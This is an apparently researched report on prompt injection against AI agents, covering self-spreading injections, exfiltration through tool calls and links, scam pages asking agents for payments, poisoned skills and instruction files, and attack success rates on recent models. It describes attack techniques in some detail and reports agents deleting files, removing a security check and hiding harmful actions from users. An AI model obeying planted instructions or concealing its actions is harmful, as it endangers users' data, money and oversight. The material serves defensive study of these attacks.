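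When Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to spread ideologies instead of actions, the agents often retold them in their own words. They kept passing something on, but the original content faded. A message about American technological dominance, for example, turned into one about the type of computer the agents ran on. The texts that lasted told each agent to copy them word for word. An attacker who wants to spread a link also needs exact copying, since a paraphrased web address is useless.

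Resistance to these attacks depends on more than a model's general ability, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will refuse. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Sonnet found the planted text in its own SOUL.md, deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, although less so when its SOUL.md had no real content.

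As a defence, the researchers added a paragraph to SOUL.md that warned of self-spreading ideas, and this stopped almost all transmission. Over 15 rounds, they tried more than 150 versions of the text to get past the warning on Haiku 4.5, but Xakep reports that none infected more than one agent in the chain. Agents with a coding task also spread the text less, mainly because the work distracted them.

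In June 2026, OpenAI found self-copying injections in its own models using GPT-Red, a system it trains to attack them. It published the finding in September. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer. Hidden text in the email asked for a reply in Spanish that quoted the whole message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant complied, so its reply contained the instruction. Email programs often quote the original message in a reply, so this copying doesn't look suspicious.

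*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes other, more damaging examples. A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file, and another injection removed a security check from a program's build process. All of this happened in simulations, and each example shows one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents infecting one another. The models were GPT-5.5 and research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI now includes self-copying attacks in its training. It had already reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol failed far less often than earlier models on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. That test does not measure trust between agents, and none of the experiments described here used the leading models of late 2026.

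### Products and open networks

Self-copying instructions can also spread through finished products, whose developers chose the settings. Håkon Måløy showed this with Microsoft's Copilot for Word (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). The attacker hides instructions in a document as tiny white text. When someone asks Copilot to write a new document based on it, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file. A manipulated market analysis from the internet could alter a company's financial report this way, and then the reports based on that one.

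Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days, with the problem still unfixed. The instructions spread only as fast as people reuse documents, so an outbreak would be much slower than one spread by email. It could also last longer, because companies keep using the same templates for years.

The security company Radware found a related flaw in ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was connected to a user's mailbox, an instruction hidden in an email could make it leak data or use the mailbox to spread the instruction further. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that information could be stolen from emails through Google's Gemini. It described a worm as a possible next step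 but did not build one.

*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (October 2026) reported on attacks that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, demonstrated on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US government, among others. Many of these systems used MCP, a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. One agent took in a malicious instruction and passed it on as an ordinary task. The next agent carried it out, although it might have refused the same request from an outsider. In some cases this made a server send requests to parts of the internal network that the attacker could not reach directly.

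Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers this essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the instruction gets in, but the second agent's trust lets the attacker get further. Ordinary software was also partly at fault. A Google tool for connecting agents to databases followed redirects to internal addresses without checking them properly, a flaw rated 8 out of 10 for severity. Google fixed it by restricting the addresses, without changing any model. A flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 was rated only 2.7.

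The agents in these cases belonged to one company or one user. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents belonging to many people read one another's posts. *Prompt Worms* reports that in January 2026, Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could access Moltbook's database and change any post. An attacker could have shown an instruction to a huge number of agents at once, without needing any of them to pass it on.

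Papadopoulos and colleagues searched real activity on Moltbook for self-spreading instructions and found several attempts, but no evidence of a very successful one. They also built their own copy of the network. The method that had produced infectious messages for pairs of agents failed there. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the effect, and infected agents reposted the text in a weakened form. The researchers achieved moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional computer virus. When an agent ran the installation script from a post, the script overwrote SOUL.md, so the attack no longer depended on the agent to copy the text correctly.

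## When the output is an action: agents that open links and run commands

In the Moltbook experiment, agents ran an installation script from a stranger's post, and no person had to click on anything. This can happen because the model writes a text request to open a page, send money or run a command, and ordinary software carries it out. An attacker who controls that text can therefore choose what the agent does.

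### One turn of the loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why some code fails. The agent can browse the web, run commands and make small payments. Like many agents, it follows a cycle that Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, describe:

1. Read. The software around the model puts together a prompt from the system prompt, a description of each tool and the programmer's request.
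2. Decide. The model writes out some reasoning, for instance that the error involves a certain library and that it should check the documentation.
3. Call. The model writes the name of the browsing tool and the address of the documentation in a fixed format, then stops. The software recognises the format, extracts the address and fetches the page.
4. Read the result. The software adds the text of the page to the prompt, and the model continues from step 2.

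The tool call in step 3 consists of tokens, just like an answer in a chat. If the page includes a claim that the library needs a paid licence, the model may next write a call to the payment tool, with the account details from the page. The software can check that the call has the right format and that the agent is allowed to pay. But nothing in the call shows whether the idea to pay came from the programmer or from the page.

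Some of the earlier attacks become more dangerous when the model can call tools. Geiping and colleagues forced a chatbot to promise a refund, which was worth something only if the dealer honoured it. A forced call to a refund tool would have issued the refund directly. The attacker doesn't need to know how the tool works. Lan and colleagues point out that an instruction in ordinary language is enough, because the model turns it into a valid call.

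Many agents ask the user for permission before a risky call, but users can switch these prompts off, sometimes more broadly than they realise. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test by Ox Security on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the old model Haiku 3.5. A malicious tool server requested a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. The server then requested a file of passwords and keys and received it without the user being asked again. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user has chosen "always allow".

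### Links that an agent should not open

An agent often finds a link in a message or a search result and has to decide whether to open it. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can make this decision from the address alone. It contains 61,845 disguised addresses. The sites behind them come from public lists of malicious websites and fall into seven kinds: phishing, malware, fraud, information theft, remote control, malicious advertising, and hacked legitimate sites.

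Whoever owns a domain can freely choose the subdomain before it and the path and parameters after it. Some disguises use these parts to imitate a well-known site by including its name. Others use them to add a recommendation, such as a path that describes the owner's site as a popular food delivery service.

The addresses appeared in ten everyday scenarios, such as tracking a parcel, looking for a job or checking the weather. In each one, the model received a few sentences recommending the link and a system prompt with instructions to assess the risk. The attack succeeded if the model accepted the address in its written verdict. For each scenario, the researchers combined 15 disguises with 21 sites and ran every test five times.

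The average success rate across the scenarios ranged from 32.9% to 99.9%, depending on the model, after the researchers had revised some of the disguises. Whenever a model accepted fewer than 10% of the addresses in a scenario, another language model studied the failures and rewrote the disguises, for up to ten rounds. The disguises were revised this way for six of the 12 models. The table gives their averages over all ten scenarios, calculated from the paper's results.

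| Model | Original disguises | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.1% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 34.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0% | 50.6% |

The other six models accepted at least half of the original addresses. The revised rates apply to an adaptive attacker who can test addresses on the target model. They may also be slightly too high, because the researchers kept the highest-scoring disguises, and some of those may have scored well by chance.

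Kong and colleagues looked at what made an address more likely to succeed:

- The weather scenario had the highest success rate, at 82.9%. Food delivery and parcel tracking had lower rates, perhaps because models are more careful when money or personal details are involved.
- Recommendations in the address worked 71.5% of the time, and imitations of known sites 60.9%. The researchers suggest that models know the real addresses of famous sites well enough to notice some of the fakes.
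- Subdomains of up to 20 characters worked better than longer ones. The length of the path and the parameters made no difference.
- Newer domain endings such as .link and .art worked better than .com and .net. Kong and colleagues nevertheless advise that attackers would do better with the old endings, which contradicts their own measurements.

They also conclude that larger models are safer, but the evidence is weak. They compared only six models, and Mistral 7B accepted 51% of the addresses while DeepSeek-V3.1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, accepted about 85%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models in the test, had the lowest acceptance rate.

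The test differs from real browsing in several ways. The sentences around the links often called them official or trusted, which makes a model more likely to accept them, but the system prompt told the model to look for risks, while a real agent is usually doing another task. Every address in the test was malicious, so a model that rejected all links would have scored perfectly despite being useless for browsing. Most of the models were also from 2023 and 2024.

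The models never saw the pages. Kong and colleagues let a working browser agent visit only three of the sites, after checking that they contained nothing worse than advertisements. The agent opened all three, so the disguised addresses do work, but these visits could not have caused any harm.

In *MalURLBench*, the model had almost nothing but the address to judge a link by. *ScamWorld* (2026) suggests that the address matters much less once an agent can browse the site. In its tests, agents based on six models browsed reconstructed scam websites. They recognised scams mainly from the content of the pages, and hiding the address had only a small effect. An agent that accepts a bad link can therefore still avoid the scam. In one case, an agent read the fine print on a page selling a course, opened the terms, discovered a hidden subscription for $29 a month, and stopped before paying.

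But opening the page can itself be dangerous. Unlike a scam page written for people, which has to persuade the agent, a page written for agents can contain instructions for the next tool call. *MalURLBench* measures how easily an attacker could get a model to open such a page. The model's lack of knowledge about addresses may be easy to correct, because a small filter that Kong and colleagues trained on similar examples rejected most of the malicious addresses.

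### Links that carry data out

In the image attacks described earlier, the application leaked private data by requesting a web address that contained the data. An agent can make the same kind of request with its browsing tool, without showing anything in its answer.

Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how often this succeeds. In their experiment, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The software automatically fetches the page and adds its title, description and text to the prompt. The attacker has hidden an instruction in one of these places. For example, it might tell the agent to test its connection first by making a web request with the user's API key (a password that programs use) in the address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's server records the key. The model then writes the summary.

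The researchers placed the instruction in the title, description, body or link text. They tried each placement with and without a redirect from another address, and told the model to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages.

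In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked normal, so a check on the answer would have missed them. The model made the request in a tool call, and the user saw only the summary it wrote separately, so the model did not need any skill at deception.

The 88.1% combines two attacks with different results. When told to send the whole secret at once, the agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and its first request contained sensitive data 96.7% of the time. When told to split the secret, it contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs, but its first request contained sensitive data only 26.3% of the time, although even a fragment counted as sensitive data.

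Lan and colleagues see this drop as evidence that splitting a secret makes the theft harder to detect. It could also mean that the model often failed at the more complicated task and sent nothing useful. Their figures for the split attack also contain an error. They report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3% of runs but in the first three requests in only 15.8%, and the second figure cannot be lower than the first. The result for whole secrets is more reliable.

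### What a 7B model can show

*Silent Egress* tested Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The researchers also made the attack easy by putting the secret directly in the prompt, using a minimal system prompt and not cleaning up the text from the page.

Such an experiment can show that the attack is possible and that checking the final answer is not enough to detect it. A larger model in the same software would also make its requests separately from its answer, but the experiment cannot show how often it would obey the instruction. Lan and colleagues argue that better models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully and use tools more reliably. They did not test this, and better models may also be better at recognising which instructions to ignore.

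One test suggests that newer models can resist indirect prompt injection. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discusses an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in 2026, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which the software approves or blocks actions instead of asking the user each time. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious package whose installation looks like a normal step in testing a program.

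An agent can leak data even if the software stops it from writing its own web addresses. Anthropic had restricted Claude's browsing tool in this way, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison reports that in July 2026 Ayush Paul found a way to exploit this. On his site, Paul claimed that Claude had to identify its user and offered one link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name by following one link after another, and the server recorded the letters. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

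### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data from any system that has all three by placing an instruction in the untrusted content to send the private data out.

An agent can also leak data without making a web request. In a 2025 attack on an agent connected to GitHub, an attacker put instructions in a public report about a software project. The agent read the user's private projects and put information about them in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. A single tool exposed the agent to the attacker's text, gave it access to private data and let it publish that data.

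Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes a similar combination in a case that the security company Noma calls ContextCrush. A developer asked a coding agent for help, and the agent fetched documentation that an attacker had poisoned with hidden instructions to read local files and send out their contents.

Some misdirection attacks don't need the full trifecta. If the programmer's agent from the start of this section reads a malicious documentation page while looking into the error, what the attacker needs depends on the instructions on the page.

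| Instruction on the page | Private data needed? | What else the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Send the programmer's API key to a server | Yes | A way to send data out |
| Pay for a fake licence | No | A payment tool |
| Delete the project | No | Permission to delete files |
| Install a malicious package | No | Permission to run commands and access to the package |
| Recommend a malicious link | No | Nothing |

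Only the theft of the key needs all three. The theft fails if the agent cannot read the key or cannot send anything to the attacker. Neither restriction necessarily prevents the false payment, because the agent needs no secret information to pay $3, and the money may go through a payment service that the programmer has approved.

A malicious package is a special case because it is itself a program. Even if the agent has no access to private data when it installs the package, once the package runs, it can search the computer for passwords and send them out without further help from the model. An agent that can run arbitrary commands may therefore give an attacker the missing parts of the trifecta.

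The trifecta is a good guide to which systems can leak data, but it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. A company that removes one of the three ingredients still has to consider payments and commands separately. Limiting network access, for instance, can stop a leak, but the model can still make a bad recommendation.

### Pages that ask agents for money

Criminals have tried to trick agents into making payments. In July 2026, news outlets covered a report by the security company Zscaler about two campaigns aimed at agents. According to the report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the first campaign used a website that looked like the documentation of a Python library. The criminals had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error would find it. They placed text off the screen, where a person would not see it, instructing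 agents to buy a developer key for $3. They repeated this in the page's metadata, the structured description that search engines read.

The page included code for sending about $3 in the cryptocurrency Ethereum to the criminals' wallet. After the payment, the page displayed a fake key so that the agent would treat the problem as solved and continue with its task. Human visitors saw a request for the same payment. Zscaler traced the campaign to a GitHub account with ten projects that linked to similar sites.

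Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the criminals may have chosen small amounts to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). This is plausible, since a criminal who can reach many agents does not need much money from each.

Zscaler built its own agent with a browser and a payment tool and tested it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and used no real money. Zscaler does not say how many times it tried each model, so the share of attempts that ended in a payment is unknown.

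The second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, and did not ask for a payment. The fake site contained hidden instructions for models to recommend it as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they could compare it with the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Giving models a trustworthy source may therefore help more than making them more suspicious.

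### Attempts and confirmed losses

Zscaler wrote that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact". The pages were real, but the agents made the payments in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The criminals' wallet had received money, but only in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that these payments came from earlier scams. The report therefore shows that criminals tried to make agents pay, but it does not identify any agent that paid them outside the tests.

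OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, loses this distinction by stating that the campaigns caused financial losses. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and Zscaler's report does not support the claim.

The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that an attack in May 2026 led to a real transfer of funds. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on X, and the chatbot Grok decoded it in a public reply. The decoded text was an order to Bankrbot, an automated trading agent, to send cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok's account. Bankrbot followed it and transferred tokens worth about $200,000.

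Bankrbot treated Grok's public posts as orders, so Grok only had to write the sentence. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this sort of attack, but the developers did not carry that protection over to the latest version. The attacker needed no private data. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* links the theft to a transaction on the public blockchain, which is evidence of the transfer itself. According to one of Bankrbot's developers, 80% of the money later came back.

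Attackers have also tried to make agents run commands. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer in the autumn. The file had the name that coding agents look for to find a project's instructions. It looked like a long, boring set of engineering guidelines, but it included an instruction for OpenAI's agent Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

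A website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without asking. Operating systems warn users before they run a downloaded program, but this was only a text file. If the user had previously worked with Codex in that folder, Codex would trust the instructions there. In Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers also wrote a different file for Claude Code. About half the time, that file made Claude Code send its requests, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server.

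These rates are far higher than the zero successes in 720 attempts against Claude Code. The attacks were different, and an agent has good reason to follow a file of project instructions, which the developer normally writes. A model can be very resistant to instructions on web pages and still obey a stranger's file if the software presents it as the user's own.

### Instructions in skills and tool servers

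Users also deliberately install instructions for their agents. A skill is a package of instructions that teaches an agent how to do a particular task. A tool server gives the agent new tools and descriptions of how to use them. Both are convenient ways to deliver malicious instructions, because the agent is supposed to follow what they contain. *skills registry threat models* (2026) adds that a skill can use every tool the user has already approved for the agent, so any skill can run commands and access the network if the agent can.

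In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a study by Ox Security of 542,207 software components, collected between July and October. They included ordinary code packages as well as skills and tool servers. Ox flagged some of them as suspicious and examined how they might do harm:

- Of the flagged tool servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which means malicious instructions in the description of a tool. Only 16% ran code during installation or loading.
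- Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code in this way. Instructions to send data out appeared in 44%.

A scanner that looks only for malicious code would therefore miss many of these components. Tool servers can be especially hard to check because 67% of them ran on the publisher's computers, where customers cannot inspect the code.

The percentages refer to flagged components, so they do not mean that a quarter of all skills are malicious. An instruction to send data out is not always an attack, since a skill for posting messages has to send them somewhere. The study counts components that could cause harm if installed, and Infosecurity Magazine reports no losses from them.

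Zscaler and Ox Security both sell security products, so they benefit when companies worry about these threats. That is a reason to look at what each number measures, though it does not make their findings false, and Zscaler published enough detail for others to check. Snyk (2026), another security company, announced that it had found 1,467 malicious payloads in a study of agent skills, but 1,467 was the number of skills with any security flaw, which could include careless mistakes as well as attacks.

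## How easily current models are coerced

Researchers measure how easily an attacker can coerce a model by attacking it many times and counting the successes. The success rates they published in 2026 range from 0% to 100%, and one paper reports that whole range for a single model. Much of this spread comes from what they counted as a success and how hard they tried.

### What a success rate counts

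Attack success rates are usually much higher per scenario than per attempt, because a single success among hundreds of failures is enough to break a scenario. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. About 0.5% of the attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, which is the more informative figure for an attacker who gets one try. Those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, which is more informative when the attacker can keep trying.

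Developers often report something in between, the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in the others, that chance is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

At 0.5% per attempt, this gives about 7% for 15 attempts and 39% for 100.

Real attempts are not independent. Anthropic attacked Claude Opus 4.6 while the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and 200 would have made success practically certain.

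The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 10% of the time in five scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 95. The average success rate is 0.5% per attempt. After 100 attempts at every scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken the five weak ones, so the result is 5% instead of the 39% expected if every scenario had a 0.5% success rate. The Arena shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At a uniform 0.5%, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios.

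A fixed attack is a text written before the test. An adaptive attacker revises the text after each failure, so later attempts can be better than earlier ones, and a defence that stops every fixed attack may still fail. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a group of cooperating AI agents attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The agents broke 13% of the scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. If their success rate per query had stayed constant, they would have reached only 26%. With just 100 scenarios, the difference could be chance, but learning would produce a difference in the same direction.

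The success rate of attacks also depends on whether researchers test the model alone or with its safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not have those safeguards, so the higher rate may be the relevant one for its customers. The agent's environment matters even more. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards.

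Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, gives the example of WASP, a 2025 test of web agents with a published attack success rate of 58.3%. That figure counts agents that took a step towards the attacker's goal. At most 17% went on to reach it.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan ran the Arena with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 different attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of these (3.2%) succeeded.

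In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used specialised tools, for instance to manage a mailbox or an online shop. Another 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The published rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

In each scenario, participants saw a conversation between a user and an agent, up to the point where the agent reads outside content, and wrote part of that content. The agent then took one turn, in which it could call several tools. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker tries to make the agent mark a different email, about an important contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary.

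Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the least. The success rates against the two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%. Across all models, attacks worked more often on agents with specialised tools (4.8%) than on computer-operating agents (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%).

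More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of scientific knowledge and found only a weak relationship, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

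### Hiding the attack from the user

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users mostly read the final answer, and the full record of tool calls is too long for most people to check. A program checked the agent's tool calls. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack, and the answer needed more than 7 on each. They used both checks in 32 scenarios, only the tool-call check in seven, and only the answer check in two.

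As a result, the published rates are lower than the rates at which agents did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the check in about 53% of those cases, for a combined rate of 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action, its answer passed only 24% of the time, so it must have carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. In the cases where its answer failed the check, the user had at least some chance of noticing.

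### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and retried them on all the models. The attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked best on the others. The set included 44 of these attacks, which succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5.

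The researchers suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. But the result could also just mean that a text that beats the hardest target will usually beat easier ones. Participants could also copy an attack from one model to the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Whatever the explanation, practising on a freely available open model is cheap but gives an attacker little help against the most resistant closed models.

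One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the model would treat the injected text as commands from someone in charge of the system. The most successful general strategy, inserting fake reasoning that looked like the model's own, worked in 4.3% of attempts. However, the organisers had switched off the reasoning mode of most models, and Dziemian and colleagues do not know whether the strategy works as well when that mode is on.

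### How generous the Arena was to attackers

Participants had advantages a criminal would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page doesn't know what the user will have asked the agent or what the agent's tools are called.

The rates that Dziemian and colleagues report average over every attempt, including beginners' first guesses, and a small number of skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. An expert with the same information might do much better than 0.5% against Opus 4.5, so the paper goes too far in calling its rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. The attackers also had only one turn, so they could not plant a second message that built on the agent's response to the first.

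As the researchers note, the rates do not measure how often agents fall for attacks in daily use, which also depends on how often they encounter one. But even a low rate can matter for a company whose agents read thousands of outside documents a day.

### Newer models on the same tests

The Arena's models date from 2025, and newer ones have done much better on several tests. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview two of the tests that Opus 4.6 had failed badly. According to hugobowne's summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model), single attacks through the graphical interface succeeded 0.43% of the time, down from 17.8% for Opus 4.6. In a test with 148 browser environments, attackers broke into one without safeguards and none with them, compared with about 80% for Opus 4.6.

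Anthropic also uses a benchmark that it developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 fixed attacks chosen because they work widely. On Claude Opus 4.8, a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026, the figures were 0.2% and 2.0%. If the attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rates would be higher, at about 7% and 3%.

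The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the results within 15 attempts for two other models: 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly, so the numbers cannot be compared with results from before the change.

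A fixed set of attacks tends to favour newer models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But some of the attacks were in the set because they had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro had not been in the competition, so no attacks were selected for working on it. The organisers also gave developers the attacks on their own models to help them make the models more resistant, so some of the progress since then may come from familiarity with this kind of attack.

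The system card for Opus 5 also reports a browser test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, so this result probably includes the effect of the safeguards around the model. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.8%.

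Comparing browser results from different system cards can be very misleading. Saban cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on which attacks succeeded in 1.29% of browser scenarios, down from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5. The 80% for Opus 4.6, a model of the same generation, comes from the later card. The attacks and safeguards may have been different, so the two figures don't show that Opus 4.6 was sixty times easier to attack than Sonnet 4.6.

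Gemini 4 Argon followed planted instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by the Italian news site Punto Informatico. The figure probably refers to attacks from the Arena, since Kurakin and colleagues cite the same Google safety report when they say that recent Gemini models score below 1% on those. The blogger thezvi, in a post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls the model's resistance "world class" but complains that the report often doesn't make clear what its scores mean.

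TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed their instructions directly into the chat, but failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. A low failure rate for direct prompt injection is therefore not evidence that an agent can safely read strangers' web pages.

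Resistance to jailbreaks is not a good substitute either. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had at first become worse at resisting jailbreaks. That does not show whether it also became worse at ignoring instructions in a web page. Similarly, the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives as its headline safety result that Beam, an open model from the company Reflection, refuses 88.9% of harmful requests. But misdirection often needs no harmful request, and Reflection had Gray Swan test prompt injection separately.

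### Why recent studies disagree

Three studies from June to November 2026 seem to contradict one another. In June, Saban reported no successes in 140 attempts on browser agents. In October, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. In November, Kurakin and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded in 99% of their scenarios on some models.

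| Study | Models | Attacks | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 19, many of them old or small | 56 fixed attacks | The attack influences what the agent does | 19.6% of runs |
| Saban, browser | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Fixed, written by hand | The agent completes the injected task | 0 of 140 runs |
| Saban, coding | The same two | Fixed, written by hand | A judge model finds that the agent did harm | 33.3% and 66.8% of runs |
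| Kurakin and colleagues | Seven, all recent | Up to 320 adaptive attempts | One exact tool call | 34% to 99% of scenarios |

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama model with only three billion parameters, which few companies would now choose for an agent. However, a model's age does not fully explain its result, because the worst result (41.9%) came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the study.

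Attack success rates vary widely even on the same model. On GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded in none of Saban's browser runs, 12.6% of Nguyen and colleagues' runs and 66.8% of Saban's coding runs. All of these attacks were fixed texts, so the differences must come from something other than the model or the attacker's persistence.

#### Where the instruction appears

Nguyen and colleagues tested agents that type commands to carry out long computer tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a website. They planted instructions in material the agents had to read, including files, settings and the output of other programs. The instructions told the agent, for example, to send out passwords or create an administrator account. GPT-5 often treated them as necessary steps of the job. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

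Saban tested browser agents on imitation websites, including those of a bank, a shop and a personnel department. The attacks planted instructions in hidden text, pop-ups and altered buttons. None of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even when the system prompt instructed it to follow any notices on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training, not the prompt.

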